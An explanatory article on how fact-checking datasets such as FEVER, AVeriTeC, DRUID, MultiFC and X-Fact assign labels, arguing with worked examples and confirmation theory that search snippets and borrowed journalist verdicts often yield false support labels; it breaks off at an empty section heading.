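# Label reliability in fact-checking datasets built from web snippets

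## How fact-checking datasets are built and scored

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge factual claims against written evidence. Journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact do this work by hand, and *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) puts the time it takes at several hours or even days per claim. Developers test the software on datasets in which each item pairs a claim with evidence and a label recording what the evidence shows about the claim. The more often the software reproduces the labels, the higher it scores.

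A score of this kind is calculated as if the labels were correct. Many of the labels are based on short extracts from web searches, and some of those extracts provide less evidence than the labels imply.

### One claim, step by step

A claim, here, is a statement that someone can check, whether it comes from a person, a web page or a language model's answer. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a large dataset of the same name, illustrates fact-checking with the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Guo and colleagues give "I woke up at 7 am today" as an example of a statement that does not qualify, because nobody could collect the evidence to check it. FEVER's annotators wrote its claims by rewording sentences from Wikipedia, often changing their meaning. Other datasets collect real statements by politicians and social-media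 users.

The next step is to search for passages, which are pieces of text that serve as evidence for or against a claim. The claim about the riots requires two Wikipedia passages, one that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that identifies that county as the country's most populous. About 17% of FEVER's claims require combining several sentences. When the search runs over the open web, the passage may be only a snippet, the short extract that a search engine shows under a result, often cut off mid-sentence.

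Someone then reads the claim beside the passages and assigns a label, in this case "supported". The gold label is the one a dataset treats as correct when it scores a system. Some datasets take this label from a journalist's published verdict or from a language model, rather than from a person who read the passages.

The verifier, the system under test, comes last. It reads the claim and the evidence and outputs a label, and a scoring program counts how often that label matches the gold one. In many set-ups the system also has to find its own evidence, so a poor search can look like poor judgment. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, measured this effect on four datasets. When they gave two of Meta's open-weight Llama language models the evidence chosen by the datasets' annotators instead of search results, accuracy rose by 14 to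 22 percentage points.

### Three labels and two questions

Most datasets use three labels. "Supported" means that the given evidence shows the claim to be true, "refuted" means that it shows the claim to be false, and "not enough information" means that it does neither. FEVER's guidelines asked annotators whether the selected sentences alone gave them strong reason to believe the claim or stronger reason to think it false. Annotators used the third label when nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim. This condition is stricter than the definition above, because another page may settle a claim that the retrieved passages leave open.

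Label schemes vary between projects. *ElementCheck* (2026), a method for scoring long answers, uses a prompt for direct verification in which "support" requires that the search results back everything in the claim and contradict none of it. If some results support a part of the claim and others contradict it, the right answer is "not enough evidence". *AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) gives conflicting evidence a fourth label, which also covers claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. Checkers of language-model answers often use only two labels, supported and unsupported, so "unsupported" covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims on which the search found nothing.

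Under any of these schemes, one label can blur whether the claim is true with whether the given evidence shows it. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because in many cases the systems never assess the evidence itself, so calling a claim true or false would go too far. *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021) adds that a model cannot detect that counter-evidence exists if it is missing from the documents the model receives.

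Whether the evidence supports a claim and whether the claim is true are separate questions, and the answers can differ in either direction. One FEVER claim is "Shakira is Canadian", and the available sentence describes her as a Colombian singer. Most people would call the claim false, but Thorne and colleagues wanted "not enough information", because a person can hold two citizenships and annotators were supposed to set aside their own knowledge of the world. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite case. A Wikipedia passage credited the film *Kick* with bringing Sajid Nadiadwala several awards for a debut director, but a Wikipedia table correctly listed only one, so the passage supports a false claim.

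Under FEVER's scoring rule, a system earns credit for "supported" or "refuted" only if it also returns a correct set of sentences. The best baseline in 2018 reached 31.87% accuracy under that rule and 50.91% on labels alone, so on roughly 19 claims in 100 it had the right label without a set of sentences that the scorers accepted. Some of those answers may have included valid evidence that the regular annotators had not recorded, which earned no credit. Expert annotators who searched Wikipedia without a suggested time limit found a good deal of such evidence (the regular annotators' recall was 72%).

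### From Wikipedia sentences to live web search

FEVER has 185,445 artificial claims and a closed, fairly tidy source, the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages. For *MultiFC*, Augenstein, Lioma and colleagues (2019) collected 34,918 naturally occurring claims from 26 fact-checking websites and paired each claim and the journalists' verdict on it with Google results. Their models used the search snippets, not the full pages. AVeriTeC, released by Schlichtkrull and colleagues in 2023, is much smaller, with 4,568 real claims. Its annotators looked up evidence on the web, and a second annotator then judged each claim from that evidence alone.

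More recent checkers split a language model's answer into individual claims, search for evidence and label each claim as supported or not, so they do not need a fixed list of claims. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, describe a line of such systems that starts with FActScore, which checked biographies against Wikipedia, and continues with SAFE, which searches the web. In their tests, five earlier checkers averaged between 16 and 107 searches per answer, while EAVer, which groups related claims and reuses evidence, needed about three.

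Once a checker of this kind is in use, there is usually no gold label to compare it with, and its outputs become the language model's score. The checker is then acting as a machine labeller, so any bias it has towards "supported" directly affects that score.

### Accuracy, macro-F1 and factual precision

Accuracy is the share of claims on which the verifier's label matches the gold label. It can mislead when one label is much more common than the others, because a verifier can score well by favouring the common one.

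Macro-F1 corrects for this. For each label, precision is the share of the verifier's uses of that label that match the gold label, and recall is the share of claims with that gold label that the verifier finds. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 values for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Usmanova and colleagues report that on AVeriTeC, where around 60% of the claims are refuted, the larger Llama model with a keyword search had an accuracy of 0.71. Its F1 was 0.82 on refuted claims and 0.71 on supported ones, but 0.20 on "not enough evidence" and zero on conflicting evidence. The average of those four values is 0.43, well below the accuracy.

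Neither measure shows which way a verifier errs, so Zheng and colleagues add a false support rate, which is the share of claims with the gold label "unsupported" that the verifier marks as supported. On one of their two test sets, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model working without search, erred heavily towards support, with a rate of 89%.

Factual precision scores a text and not a verifier. It is the share of the claims in the text that are judged supported:

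$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{\text{number of claims}}$$

Min and colleagues had people apply the measure to biographies written by three systems of the time. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. The measure does not penalize omissions, so a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts. Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind it: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions hold reasonably well there. *FactCorrector* (2026) keeps the requirement that a passage support the claim "undebatably", but lists Google Search among the possible sources. The first and third assumptions seem much less likely to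 hold on the open web.

Even labels based on Wikipedia contained errors. Min and colleagues checked 30 of PerplexityAI's "not supported" facts and found that 10% were annotation errors. In one case, Zamfir Arbore's own page didn't mention that he had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, but the newspaper's page did. This is a missed support label, meaning a label that denies support when the evidence provides it. Because the sample contained only "not supported" facts, it could not reveal facts wrongly labeled "supported".

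### Agreement between annotators

Dataset builders usually defend their labels by having two or more people label the same items and reporting how often they agree. Raw agreement flatters them, since two people who both say "supported" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa takes the luck out:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators choose between "supported" and "not supported", agree on 80 of 100 items, and each say "supported" 70% of the time. By chance, both would say "supported" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the items and "not supported" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so $p_e$ is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

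For FEVER, five people labelled each of 7,506 claims, and their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among a group of annotators. For AVeriTeC, Schlichtkrull and colleagues had 100 claims annotated twice and report two scores for the same annotations, 0.619 and 0.503. The higher score treats the four labels as equally likely by chance, while the lower one, Fleiss' kappa, uses how often each label actually came up. Both correspond to raw agreement of about 71%. The second set of annotators also gathered their own evidence, so some disagreements may come from what they found rather than how they read it.

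A high kappa shows that annotators apply the same standard, but that standard may be wrong. For example, two annotators who both accept any passage on the right subject will agree very well.

### A false support label

For the Rodney King claim, the search might return only the passage placing the riots in Los Angeles County. An annotator who happens to know that this is the country's most populous county might then mark the claim "supported". The claim is true, but the passage doesn't mention population, so it establishes only part of the claim. The item therefore has a false support label, meaning a "supported" label on evidence that does not establish every part of the claim.

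Thorne and colleagues checked 227 FEVER items themselves and found only 4 with the wrong label. Most of the faulty items had the right label but too little evidence for it.

The item is labelled "supported", although the passage doesn't contain enough information to verify the claim. A verifier that correctly answers "not enough information" is therefore marked wrong, while one that answers "supported" for any passage mentioning the riots is marked right. If a system matches labels like these 80% of the time, that figure alone doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from checking the evidence.

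## Topical relevance, partial support and sufficient support

The "supported" label on the Rodney King claim is wrong only if "supported" requires more than a passage on the same subject. A passage is topically relevant if it is about the same subject as the claim, whatever it implies about the claim's truth. It partially supports the claim if it establishes some parts but not all. Support is sufficient when one passage, or several together, establishes every part of the claim, and only sufficient support justifies the label.

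Most of the difficulty is in deciding what "establishes" means. A passage establishes part of a claim if it gives a reader strong reason to accept that part. The reader assumes the passage is accurate and adds only the background knowledge that the guidelines allow. The passage can be mistaken, as the Wikipedia text about the film *Kick* was, and still support the claim. The assumption of accuracy does not cover statements that the passage merely quotes or repeats, so an article that quotes a rumour to debunk it does not support the rumour.

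### Six passages about one bridge

The claim "The Lindmark Bridge opened in 1932 after four years of construction" has two parts, the opening year and the length of construction. It comes from an article about a road bridge in a harbour town. The bridge, the claim and the passages below are invented.

| Invented passage | Judgement |
|---|---|
| "Steel bridges of the period often took three to five years to build." | Topical relevance only |
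| "The Lindmark Bridge crosses the river just north of the old harbour." | Topical relevance only |
| "The Lindmark Bridge opened to traffic in 1932." | Partial support |
| "The Lindmark Bridge, a railway viaduct in the northern hills, took four years to build." | No support (a different bridge) |
| Forum post: "Did you know? The Lindmark Bridge opened in 1932 after four years of construction." | Topical relevance only |
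| Town engineer's register: "Lindmark Bridge. Work begun May 1928. Opened to traffic May 1932." | Sufficient support |

The remark about steel bridges makes four years sound plausible but doesn't confirm it, since the remark would be just as true if this bridge had taken three. The text about the viaduct is on a different subject, though a search engine that matches words would probably rank it highly. FEVER's annotators met this problem with the claim "David Beckham was with United". A sentence about Manchester United looks like obvious evidence, but Thorne and colleagues point out that Wikipedia has many Uniteds, including an airline. Their annotators could usually tell which one a claim referred to because they knew which page it came from, which someone who sees only the claim and a snippet doesn't know.

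The forum post is harder to classify. Its wording covers both parts of the claim, so it would count as sufficient under a rule based only on wording. But if the poster copied the sentence from the original article, the post adds no independent evidence, because it would have repeated the article's year even if that year were wrong. A dataset needs an explicit rule for passages that may have been copied.

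### Raising a probability and making it high

The remark about steel bridges makes the claim slightly more likely, so a reader could say in good faith that it supports the claim. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished two senses of "confirm" that are relevant here. Evidence confirms a hypothesis in the first sense if it raises the hypothesis's probability, and in the second if the hypothesis's probability given the evidence is high. Maher (2005), in *Confirmation Theory*, calls these incremental and absolute confirmation, and argues that Carl Hempel, in a classic paper on confirmation, relied on the incremental sense for two of his principles and on the absolute sense for two others.

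Bayes' rule shows how far apart the two can be. Write H for the claim and E for the passage. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the passage is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}$$

A reader with no view either way starts at a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. If the remark about steel bridges has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which may be too high, the odds become 1.1 to 1 and the probability becomes 1.1/2.1, or 0.52. A passage with a likelihood ratio of 20 gives a probability of 20/21, or 0.95. Both passages raise the probability, but only the second makes it high.

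A high final probability isn't enough either. If an annotator is already 95% sure of the claim, the odds are 19 to 1. The remark about steel bridges raises them to 20.9 to 1, and the probability is still about 0.95. The annotator ends up as confident as the neutral reader who saw strong evidence, even though the remark added almost no support. In Maher's more extreme example, evidence that it is raining confirms, in the absolute sense, that all triangles have three sides. Evidence can even lower a hypothesis's probability and still leave it above the threshold.

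A "supported" label therefore requires both that the claim's probability is high after reading the passage and that the passage is what made it high. Maher concludes that neither condition matches what people ordinarily mean by "confirm", but that both are probably components of it. The two conditions coincide for a reader who starts at 0.5, because that reader reaches 0.95 only if the likelihood ratio is at least 19. Telling annotators to set aside outside knowledge is in effect asking them to start from a neutral position, although people don't always manage it.

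Some philosophers would define support solely as an increase in a claim's probability. *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support* (2022) reworks Carnap's project this way and drops the aim of linking confirmation to how strongly someone should believe a hypothesis. This approach has some appeal for labelling because it keeps an annotator's prior beliefs out of the definition. It would still need a minimum increase, or a ratio of 1.1 would count as support.

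Partial support shows why sufficient support requires a minimum probability as well as an increase. If the two parts of the bridge claim are independent and each has a starting probability of 0.5, the whole claim starts at 0.25. The passage that gives only the opening year, with a likelihood ratio of 20 for that part, raises the part's probability to about 0.95 and the whole claim's to about 0.48. This nearly doubles the claim's probability, but the claim is still slightly more likely to be false than true.

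This problem is closely related to what philosophers call the irrelevant conjunction paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple account in which evidence confirms any hypothesis that logically predicts it. Evidence for one statement then also confirms that statement joined to any unrelated one. One response is to accept this but credit only the part that the evidence bears on, which is roughly what a "partial support" label does.

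Nelson Goodman proposed a stricter rule, that evidence confirms a hypothesis only if it raises the probability of every component. Maher objects that nobody has said what a component is. If every logical consequence counts, then so do statements that are true by definition. Nothing can raise the probability of those statements, so no evidence could confirm any hypothesis.

Whether a passage gives partial or sufficient support can depend on how a sentence is divided into claims. Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Factcheck-Bench*, split ChatGPT's answers into individual claims and found the idea of an "atomic" claim subjective. In their example, an annotator could check the sentence "Canada is a constitutional monarchy and as such does not have a king" as one claim or as two. A passage that establishes only that Canada is a constitutional monarchy gives partial support to the sentence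 as a single claim, but if the sentence is split, the passage gives sufficient support to the first claim and none to the second.

### The false-variant test

Annotators can't calculate likelihood ratios for web snippets, but they can compare the claim with a version that has one detail wrong. Call this false variant V. Applying Bayes' rule to both gives:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(V \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid V)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(V)}$$

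If the passage fits a false variant of the claim as well as it fits the claim itself, the first fraction on the right is 1, and reading the passage does not change how likely the reader thinks the claim is relative to the variant. The passage therefore does not support the claim over that variant.

The claim that the bridge opened in 1932 after four years of construction needs at least one variant for each part, such as "opened in 1934 after four years" and "opened in 1932 after six years". The passage about the harbour is equally consistent with the claim and both variants. The passage giving the opening year rules out the first variant but not the second, so evidence for the construction time is still missing. The engineer's register rules out both variants.

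Variants should be close to the claim, because a weak passage can often rule out one that is far from it. The remark about steel bridges gives a range of three to five years, so it seems to pass against the six-year variant but fails against a three-year one.

Passing the test doesn't prove sufficient support, because a passage can fit the claim only a little better than the variant. The forum post's text contradicts both variants, so the annotator has to ask instead whether someone would still have written it if the bridge had really opened in 1934, as someone copying the sentence would have.

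The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a similar idea in the philosophy of science, called eliminativism, to Francis Bacon. It holds that a favourable result supports a hypothesis only if that result would have been unlikely had the hypothesis been false. According to the encyclopedia, the approach is most convincing for controlled experiments, where researchers can work out how unlikely the result would have been. An annotator has to guess, but this is usually easy when the claim contains a year or a number.

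### How four datasets draw the line

FEVER has no label for partial support. An annotator who finds a sentence covering part of a claim has to add other sentences until the set is sufficient, or drop that sentence and keep looking. In the body of the paper, the labelling question that decides what is sufficient uses the phrase "strong reason" to believe the claim, but the guidelines in the appendix use "stronger reason".

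Read literally, these are different tests. A neutral reader has stronger reason to believe a claim than to reject it once its probability passes 0.5, and a likelihood ratio of 1.1 is enough for that. Strong reason requires a ratio of around 20. Probably few annotators read the question this closely, and the same guidelines ask for a "definitive statement", which points to the stricter reading.

One of the guidelines' examples seems to break the rule. The claim is that George Washington was a soldier, born in 1732. According to the guidelines, a sentence describing him as a politician, a soldier and the first president supports the whole claim with no further information, but the sentence as printed gives no year of birth. The most likely explanation is that the example lost the dates Wikipedia puts in brackets after a person's name. Even so, an annotator who learned from it would have learned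 to accept partial support. The guidelines also give a correct example, which combines a sentence about his military command with another that gives his date of birth.

For Factcheck-Bench, Wang and colleagues collected five passages for each of 661 claims and graded every passage as complete support, partial support, refuting or irrelevant. In their example of partial support, the claim is that Elon Musk is the founder, CEO and chief engineer of SpaceX, but the passage mentions only that he is CEO. WiCE, a 2023 dataset that checks Wikipedia sentences against the web pages they cite, also has a "partially supported" label between "supported" and "not supported".

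A separate grade for partial support helps only if people keep it when they use the data. Wang and colleagues tested how well language models could reproduce their grades and found that a small Llama 2 model hardly ever chose partial support. For a second comparison, they merged partial with complete support, and ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 0.365 with four labels to 0.567 with three. Some of that rise is expected because three labels are easier to guess than four. The merger also means that the SpaceX passage counts as support for all three job titles.

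DRUID separates topical relevance from support most explicitly. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) built it for *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which studies how language models use text found by web search. Annotators first mark whether a passage is relevant. Under the guidelines, a passage is relevant if it is on the same topic as the claim or about the same people, places or organisations. Annotators then choose one of six stances. "Supports" and "refutes" are for sufficient evidence, and the other four are for insufficient evidence that leans towards support, leans towards refutation, is contradictory or is neutral.

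The guidelines illustrate the scale with the claim that the First Amendment does not protect hate speech. A passage noting that free speech has some exceptions is relevant but neutral. A passage stating that hate speech is unprotected in *most* situations leans towards support but is still insufficient. A report that someone made the claim on Facebook is neutral, because it shows only that the person said it.

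DRUID's annotators may choose "supports" for a claim with several parts only if the passage supports all of them, but one refuted part is enough for "refutes". Claims with more parts are therefore harder to support and easier to refute. The guidelines also exclude repetitions of the claim that clearly serve only to show what the text is discussing. This exclusion would cover a fact-checker quoting a rumour, but probably not the invented forum post, whose author states the claim as fact.

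When building the DRUID dataset, Hagström and colleagues filtered out sentences that were nearly identical to the claim. Before they did, the model that ranked passages tended to pick text that did little more than repeat the claim. Even after filtering, 4.6% of the passages contain the claim word for word.

### How often relevant passages fall short

DRUID pairs 1,329 claims from seven fact-checking sources with up to five passages each, for a total of 5,490 pairs. One passage is the fact-checker's own summary, and the others come from pages found through Google and Bing. Two annotators judged each pair, and their agreement was 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. Agreement ranged from 0.50 to 0.80 depending on the source of the claims. Hagström and colleagues found that dividing "insufficient" into finer grades improved agreement, which suggests that some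 disagreement in coarser schemes comes from passages that partly support or contradict a claim but are not enough to decide it.

Annotators marked 5,399 of the 5,490 passages as relevant, or 98%. Their stances were as follows:

| Stance | Passages | Share of relevant passages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supports | 909 | 17% |
| Insufficient, leaning towards support | 685 | 13% |
| Insufficient, neutral | 1,078 | 20% |
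| Insufficient, contradictory | 410 | 8% |
| Insufficient, leaning towards refutation | 557 | 10% |
| Refutes | 1,760 | 33% |

About half of the passages were insufficient or had no clear stance. Hagström and colleagues describe this as a finding about automatically retrieved text, but the counts include the fact-checkers' summaries, which make up 17% of the claim-passage pairs and usually state a verdict. If all of those summaries had a clear stance, about 60% of the passages from search would be insufficient or have no clear stance. The figure also depends on how the passages were chosen, since at least two per claim had to predate the claim and so were written before anyone had checked it.

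The 685 passages that lean towards support are the most likely source of false support labels. Counting them as support would raise the number of supporting passages from 909 to 1,594, of which 43% would be insufficient. The DRUID counts show how many passages could be mislabelled this way, but not how often annotators elsewhere make this mistake. The 557 passages that lean towards refutation create the same risk for "refuted" labels.

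Factcheck-Bench seems to show the opposite, since Wang and colleagues report that more than half of their retrieved passages were irrelevant. This is at least partly because the two datasets define relevance differently. In Factcheck-Bench, a passage is irrelevant if it doesn't mention the fact in the claim, so the sentence placing the Lindmark Bridge north of the harbour would be irrelevant there but relevant in DRUID. Comparing relevance rates across datasets without checking the definitions is likely to mislead. In both datasets, much of the retrieved text could not settle the claim.

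Ullrich, Drchal and colleagues (2022) adapted FEVER to Czech by translating the English claims and replacing each English Wikipedia introduction with the introduction of the Czech page on the same subject. When they checked 1,257 claims against the new evidence, they found that the Czech text didn't contain enough information in 28% of cases. Matching pages by subject kept the evidence topically relevant, but the Czech text often left out the fact that the claim depended on.

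Software can also learn to confuse topical relevance with support. FEVER's "not enough information" claims have no evidence attached, so Thorne and colleagues trained one version of their verifier by pairing these claims with random Wikipedia sentences and another by pairing them with sentences from the page closest to the claim. When given the annotators' evidence, the version trained on random sentences was more accurate (88.0% against 80.8%). In the full system, which had to find its own evidence, it was less accurate (23.5% against 32.6%). Its "not enough information" training examples contained only unrelated text, so it often classified related but uninformative text as support or refutation.

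### Harvard, Copenhagen and background knowledge

A label can depend on a single step missing from the evidence. The FEVER claim "Harvard University is the first University in the U.S." is labelled "supported", based on a sentence calling Harvard the country's oldest institution of higher learning. In *A Multi-Level Attention Model for Evidence-Based Fact Checking*, Kruengkrai, Yamagishi and Wang (2021) found this claim among 100 errors shared by two versions of their verifier, both of which answered "not enough information". They agree that the sentence doesn't directly support the claim, and note that people still dispute which university was first.

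The false-variant test gives the same result. Suppose Harvard was the oldest college but another institution was the first to become a university. The sentence about Harvard fits that case equally well, so the item has a false support label.

The Czech case comes from CTKFacts, a dataset that Ullrich and colleagues built from news agency reports. The evidence is that a new opera house has opened in Copenhagen, and the claim is that Denmark has a new opera house. They count this as an error unless another passage connects Copenhagen with Denmark, because the annotator has supplied that connection from memory.

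That ruling may be too strict. If "supported" requires strict entailment, meaning that the words of the passage alone must guarantee the claim, the label excludes evidence that any sensible reader would accept, because all reading uses background knowledge. The engineer's register for the Lindmark Bridge doesn't state the figure of four years, so the reader has to subtract 1928 from 1932. In one FEVER item, the claim is that the film *Philomena* was nominated for seven awards, and the evidence lists four BAFTA nominations and three Golden Globe nominations. Kruengkrai and colleagues report that their verifier labelled the claim refuted, which they attribute to its inability to add four and three.

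Confirmation theory supports the objectors. Maher writes that a full statement of confirmation always names the background evidence. A single toss that lands heads confirms that a coin has two heads if both sides are known to be the same, but not if the coin is known to be normal. Similarly, the opera house passage is sufficient only if the reader is allowed to use the fact that Copenhagen is in Denmark.

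A guideline can state which background knowledge annotators may use. It has to do so before they see the passages, because a convenient assumption can connect almost any passage to a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on the basic account of confirmation, any evidence compatible with a hypothesis confirms it under some assumption. For example, an annotator who could assume that any bridge north of the harbour opened in 1932 could label a passage that gives only a bridge's location as support for the claim that it opened that year.

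Under FEVER's guidelines, annotators may not use outside knowledge, as with the Shakira claim, but they may use common sense. A sentence calling Frank Sinatra a singer is enough to support the claim that he was a musician. For the claim that Colin Firth is a Gemini, his date of birth is not enough, so the annotator must also add the page giving the star sign's dates. The annotators later agreed on eleven more rules for common cases, including that someone who won five Academy Awards also won three. This rule helps with *Philomena*, because the evidence says the film was "also" nominated for the seven awards, which suggests there were more.

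DRUID's guidelines are stricter and bar any outside knowledge related to the claim. Strict rules like this tend to miss support that an ordinary reader would recognize, while loose rules tend to produce false support labels. Published examples include both kinds of error. Besides the Harvard example, Kruengkrai and colleagues show a "supported" label on the claim that the guitarist Mick Thomson was born in Ohio, although according to the evidence he was born in Iowa. They also show a "refuted" label on the claim that heavy metal developed in the United Kingdom, although the evidence names both the United Kingdom and the United States, which arguably supports the claim. They chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples can't be used to estimate an error rate.

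In CTKFacts, insufficient evidence, as in the Copenhagen example, was the least common of five types of annotation problem. The most common was wrongly marking claims as refuted, such as rejecting the claim that Prague had opened a new museum because the evidence mentioned a new cinema.

Annotators can avoid much of the argument by writing down the missing step. FEVER's labelling question already prompts uncertain annotators to consider what information they would have to add. For the opera house, the added fact is that Copenhagen is in Denmark. An annotator can find a source for that in seconds, and the two passages together give sufficient support. For Harvard, the annotator would have to write that the country's oldest institution of higher learning was also its first university, which is the point in dispute. Some steps will fall between these two cases, and where careful readers can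 defend either answer, the item is ambiguous rather than mislabelled.

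## Search snippets and verdicts borrowed from fact-checkers

FEVER's and DRUID's annotators read the passages, though they could misjudge them. In MultiFC and X-Fact, two of the largest collections of real claims, a search engine picks the passages, a journalist's published verdict on the claim becomes the label, and nobody marks whether the passages justify the verdict. Either the search or the borrowed verdict can produce a false support label.

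### Using the claim as the search query

For MultiFC, Augenstein and colleagues searched Google for each claim word for word and kept the ten highest-ranked results. They gave their models snippets rather than full pages because pages are long and may contain tables, images and videos. They also argued that a snippet summarises the part of the page most related to the claim.

According to Google's *Control your snippets in search results*, a guide for website owners, the search engine creates snippets automatically, mostly from a page's own text, to preview the content that best relates to a particular search. One page can therefore have different snippets for different searches. "Related" here means topically relevant, so if the search is the claim itself, the snippet will tend to be the part of the page that most resembles the claim, whether the page confirms or denies it.

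Cutting the text short can then remove the words that matter. In the invented examples below, the query is the claim that the Lindmark Bridge opened in 1932 after four years of construction. All three pages produce the same snippet: "… Lindmark Bridge opened in 1932 after four years of construction."

| Full sentence on the invented page | What the snippet leaves out |
|---|---|
| "It is a myth that the Lindmark Bridge opened in 1932 after four years of construction." | The negation |
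| "The toll house beside the Lindmark Bridge opened in 1932 after four years of construction." | The subject |
| "March 1929: the council promises to have the Lindmark Bridge opened in 1932 after four years of construction." | The date, and the fact that this was a promise |

The snippet passes the false-variant test because it contradicts both a 1934 opening and a six-year construction time. None of the three pages supports the claim, but someone who sees only the snippet can't tell.

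Truncation can also remove good evidence. *X-FACT* (Gupta and Srikumar, 2021) contains 31,189 claims in 25 languages. It uses the snippets of the top five Google results as evidence, because its language model could read only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Gupta and Srikumar examined 100 Hindi examples by hand and found that only 45% of the snippets had enough information to classify the claim, whereas the full web pages were enough for 83% of the examples. In much of that gap, the page had the evidence and the snippet left it out. If such a claim is true, it would be wrong to label the snippet as supporting it, even though the page does. Gupta and Srikumar call the analysis preliminary, and they don't report how many snippets supported the wrong verdict, like the one in the table.

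The claim is often a poor search query. A person checking the claim about the bridge would look for the town engineer's records, which may not share a single phrase with the claim. For 20 AVeriTeC claims, Schlichtkrull and colleagues searched Google with the claim and with questions a language model had written about it, and found useful evidence for 9. They would have found it for 16 with the questions written by human annotators.

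Searching for a sentence also favours pages that repeat it, and if the sentence is a rumour, those pages are often spreading it. DRUID's builders filtered out near-copies of the claim for this reason. In MultiFC, Augenstein and colleagues found that their model ranked evidence highly when it shared many words with the claim. *Fact Checking Beyond Training Set* (2024), which reuses MultiFC, suggests that search results tend to agree because Google may verify claims internally and return consistent evidence. Copying would explain the agreement just as well, since pages that copy a claim agree with each other even when the claim is false.

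### Answering from snippets alone

A snippet can also accurately reflect a page that is out of date. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna whether "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal" was accurate, and gave the date as 8 August 2026. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had taken over as chief executive on 1 March.

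The test set has 225 facts of this kind, each with an outdated value and a current one that took effect after the models' training data ended. For 223 of them, Walters and colleagues gave Luna and six configurations of open-weight models the same ten search results, along with tools for opening the pages. The models opened no pages in 2.6% to 76.0% of search sessions, depending on the model.

In sports cases, where the question was usually which club a player belongs to, the open-weight models gave stale answers 20.2% of the time (53 of 262) when they answered from snippets alone and 2.1% of the time (1 of 48) when they opened a page and cited it. Across all subjects and models, the rates were 6.4% from snippets alone and 1.3% with a cited page. Sports snippets are unusually misleading because they so often include both the old club and the new one. At least one snippet named the new club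 for 34 of the 47 sports facts, and at least one named the old club for 33, so the models saw both for at least 20 facts.

These rates don't prove that opening the page caused the difference. The models chose when to open one, the weakest model opened the fewest, and a rate based on a single stale answer out of 48 is imprecise. A second experiment comes closer to a fair test. Walters and colleagues took 50 claims naming an athlete's former club and either let the models search or put the athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt. Google's gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of the 50 outdated claims when it had to search, and opened no page in any of those 14 cases. With the page in the prompt, it endorsed none. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b endorsed 11 of 47 when searching and 1 of 50 with the page. The small qwen3-8b improved only from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49, so providing the right page doesn't always prevent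 the error.

In the runs that Walters and colleagues compared with Luna's own web search, models endorsed an outdated claim in 490 of 2,627 cases and wrongly rejected a claim in 568 of 2,640.

### A correct verdict can be the wrong label

MultiFC's labels are the journalists' own verdicts, and its 26 sites use between 2 and 27 labels each, including "not the whole story" and "grass roots movement!". Augenstein and colleagues had no labels for the search results, so their model had to learn which results were useful from only the verdict on the claim. For X-Fact, Gupta and Srikumar translated the verdicts of non-English sites and mapped them to seven labels. Five form a scale from "true" to "false", and the other two are for claims that were unverifiable or fitted nowhere else.

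The verdicts come from professionals, and most are probably right. But the journalists judged each claim on everything they found, which may include interviews, emails and documents that no search result contains.

Suppose a journalist phones the archive in the bridge's town, has someone read out the engineer's register, and rates the claim true. A Google search for the claim returns the passage saying that the bridge crosses the river north of the old harbour. The dataset then stores "true" beside that passage. The verdict is correct, but the passage doesn't support the claim, so the pair has a false support label.

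When a claim is false, a borrowed verdict can make the opposite error and miss support that the snippet gives. If the claim gives 1932 for a bridge that opened in 1934, and the search returns a detailed but mistaken local history with the same wrong date, the dataset stores "false" beside a passage that supports the claim. Such missed support may well be more common than wrongly labelled support on true claims, because fact-checkers mostly choose false claims.

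Augenstein and colleagues correctly present their labels as verdicts on claims, but problems arise when someone later reads them as descriptions of the evidence. *Fact Checking Beyond Training Set* relabels MultiFC's "true" claims as "Support" and all the rest as "Refute" to make the dataset suitable for ordinary fact-checking experiments. Taken literally, the new label for a "mostly true" claim means that the search results refute it, though nobody has compared the claim with those results.

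### What Glockner, Hou and Gurevych found

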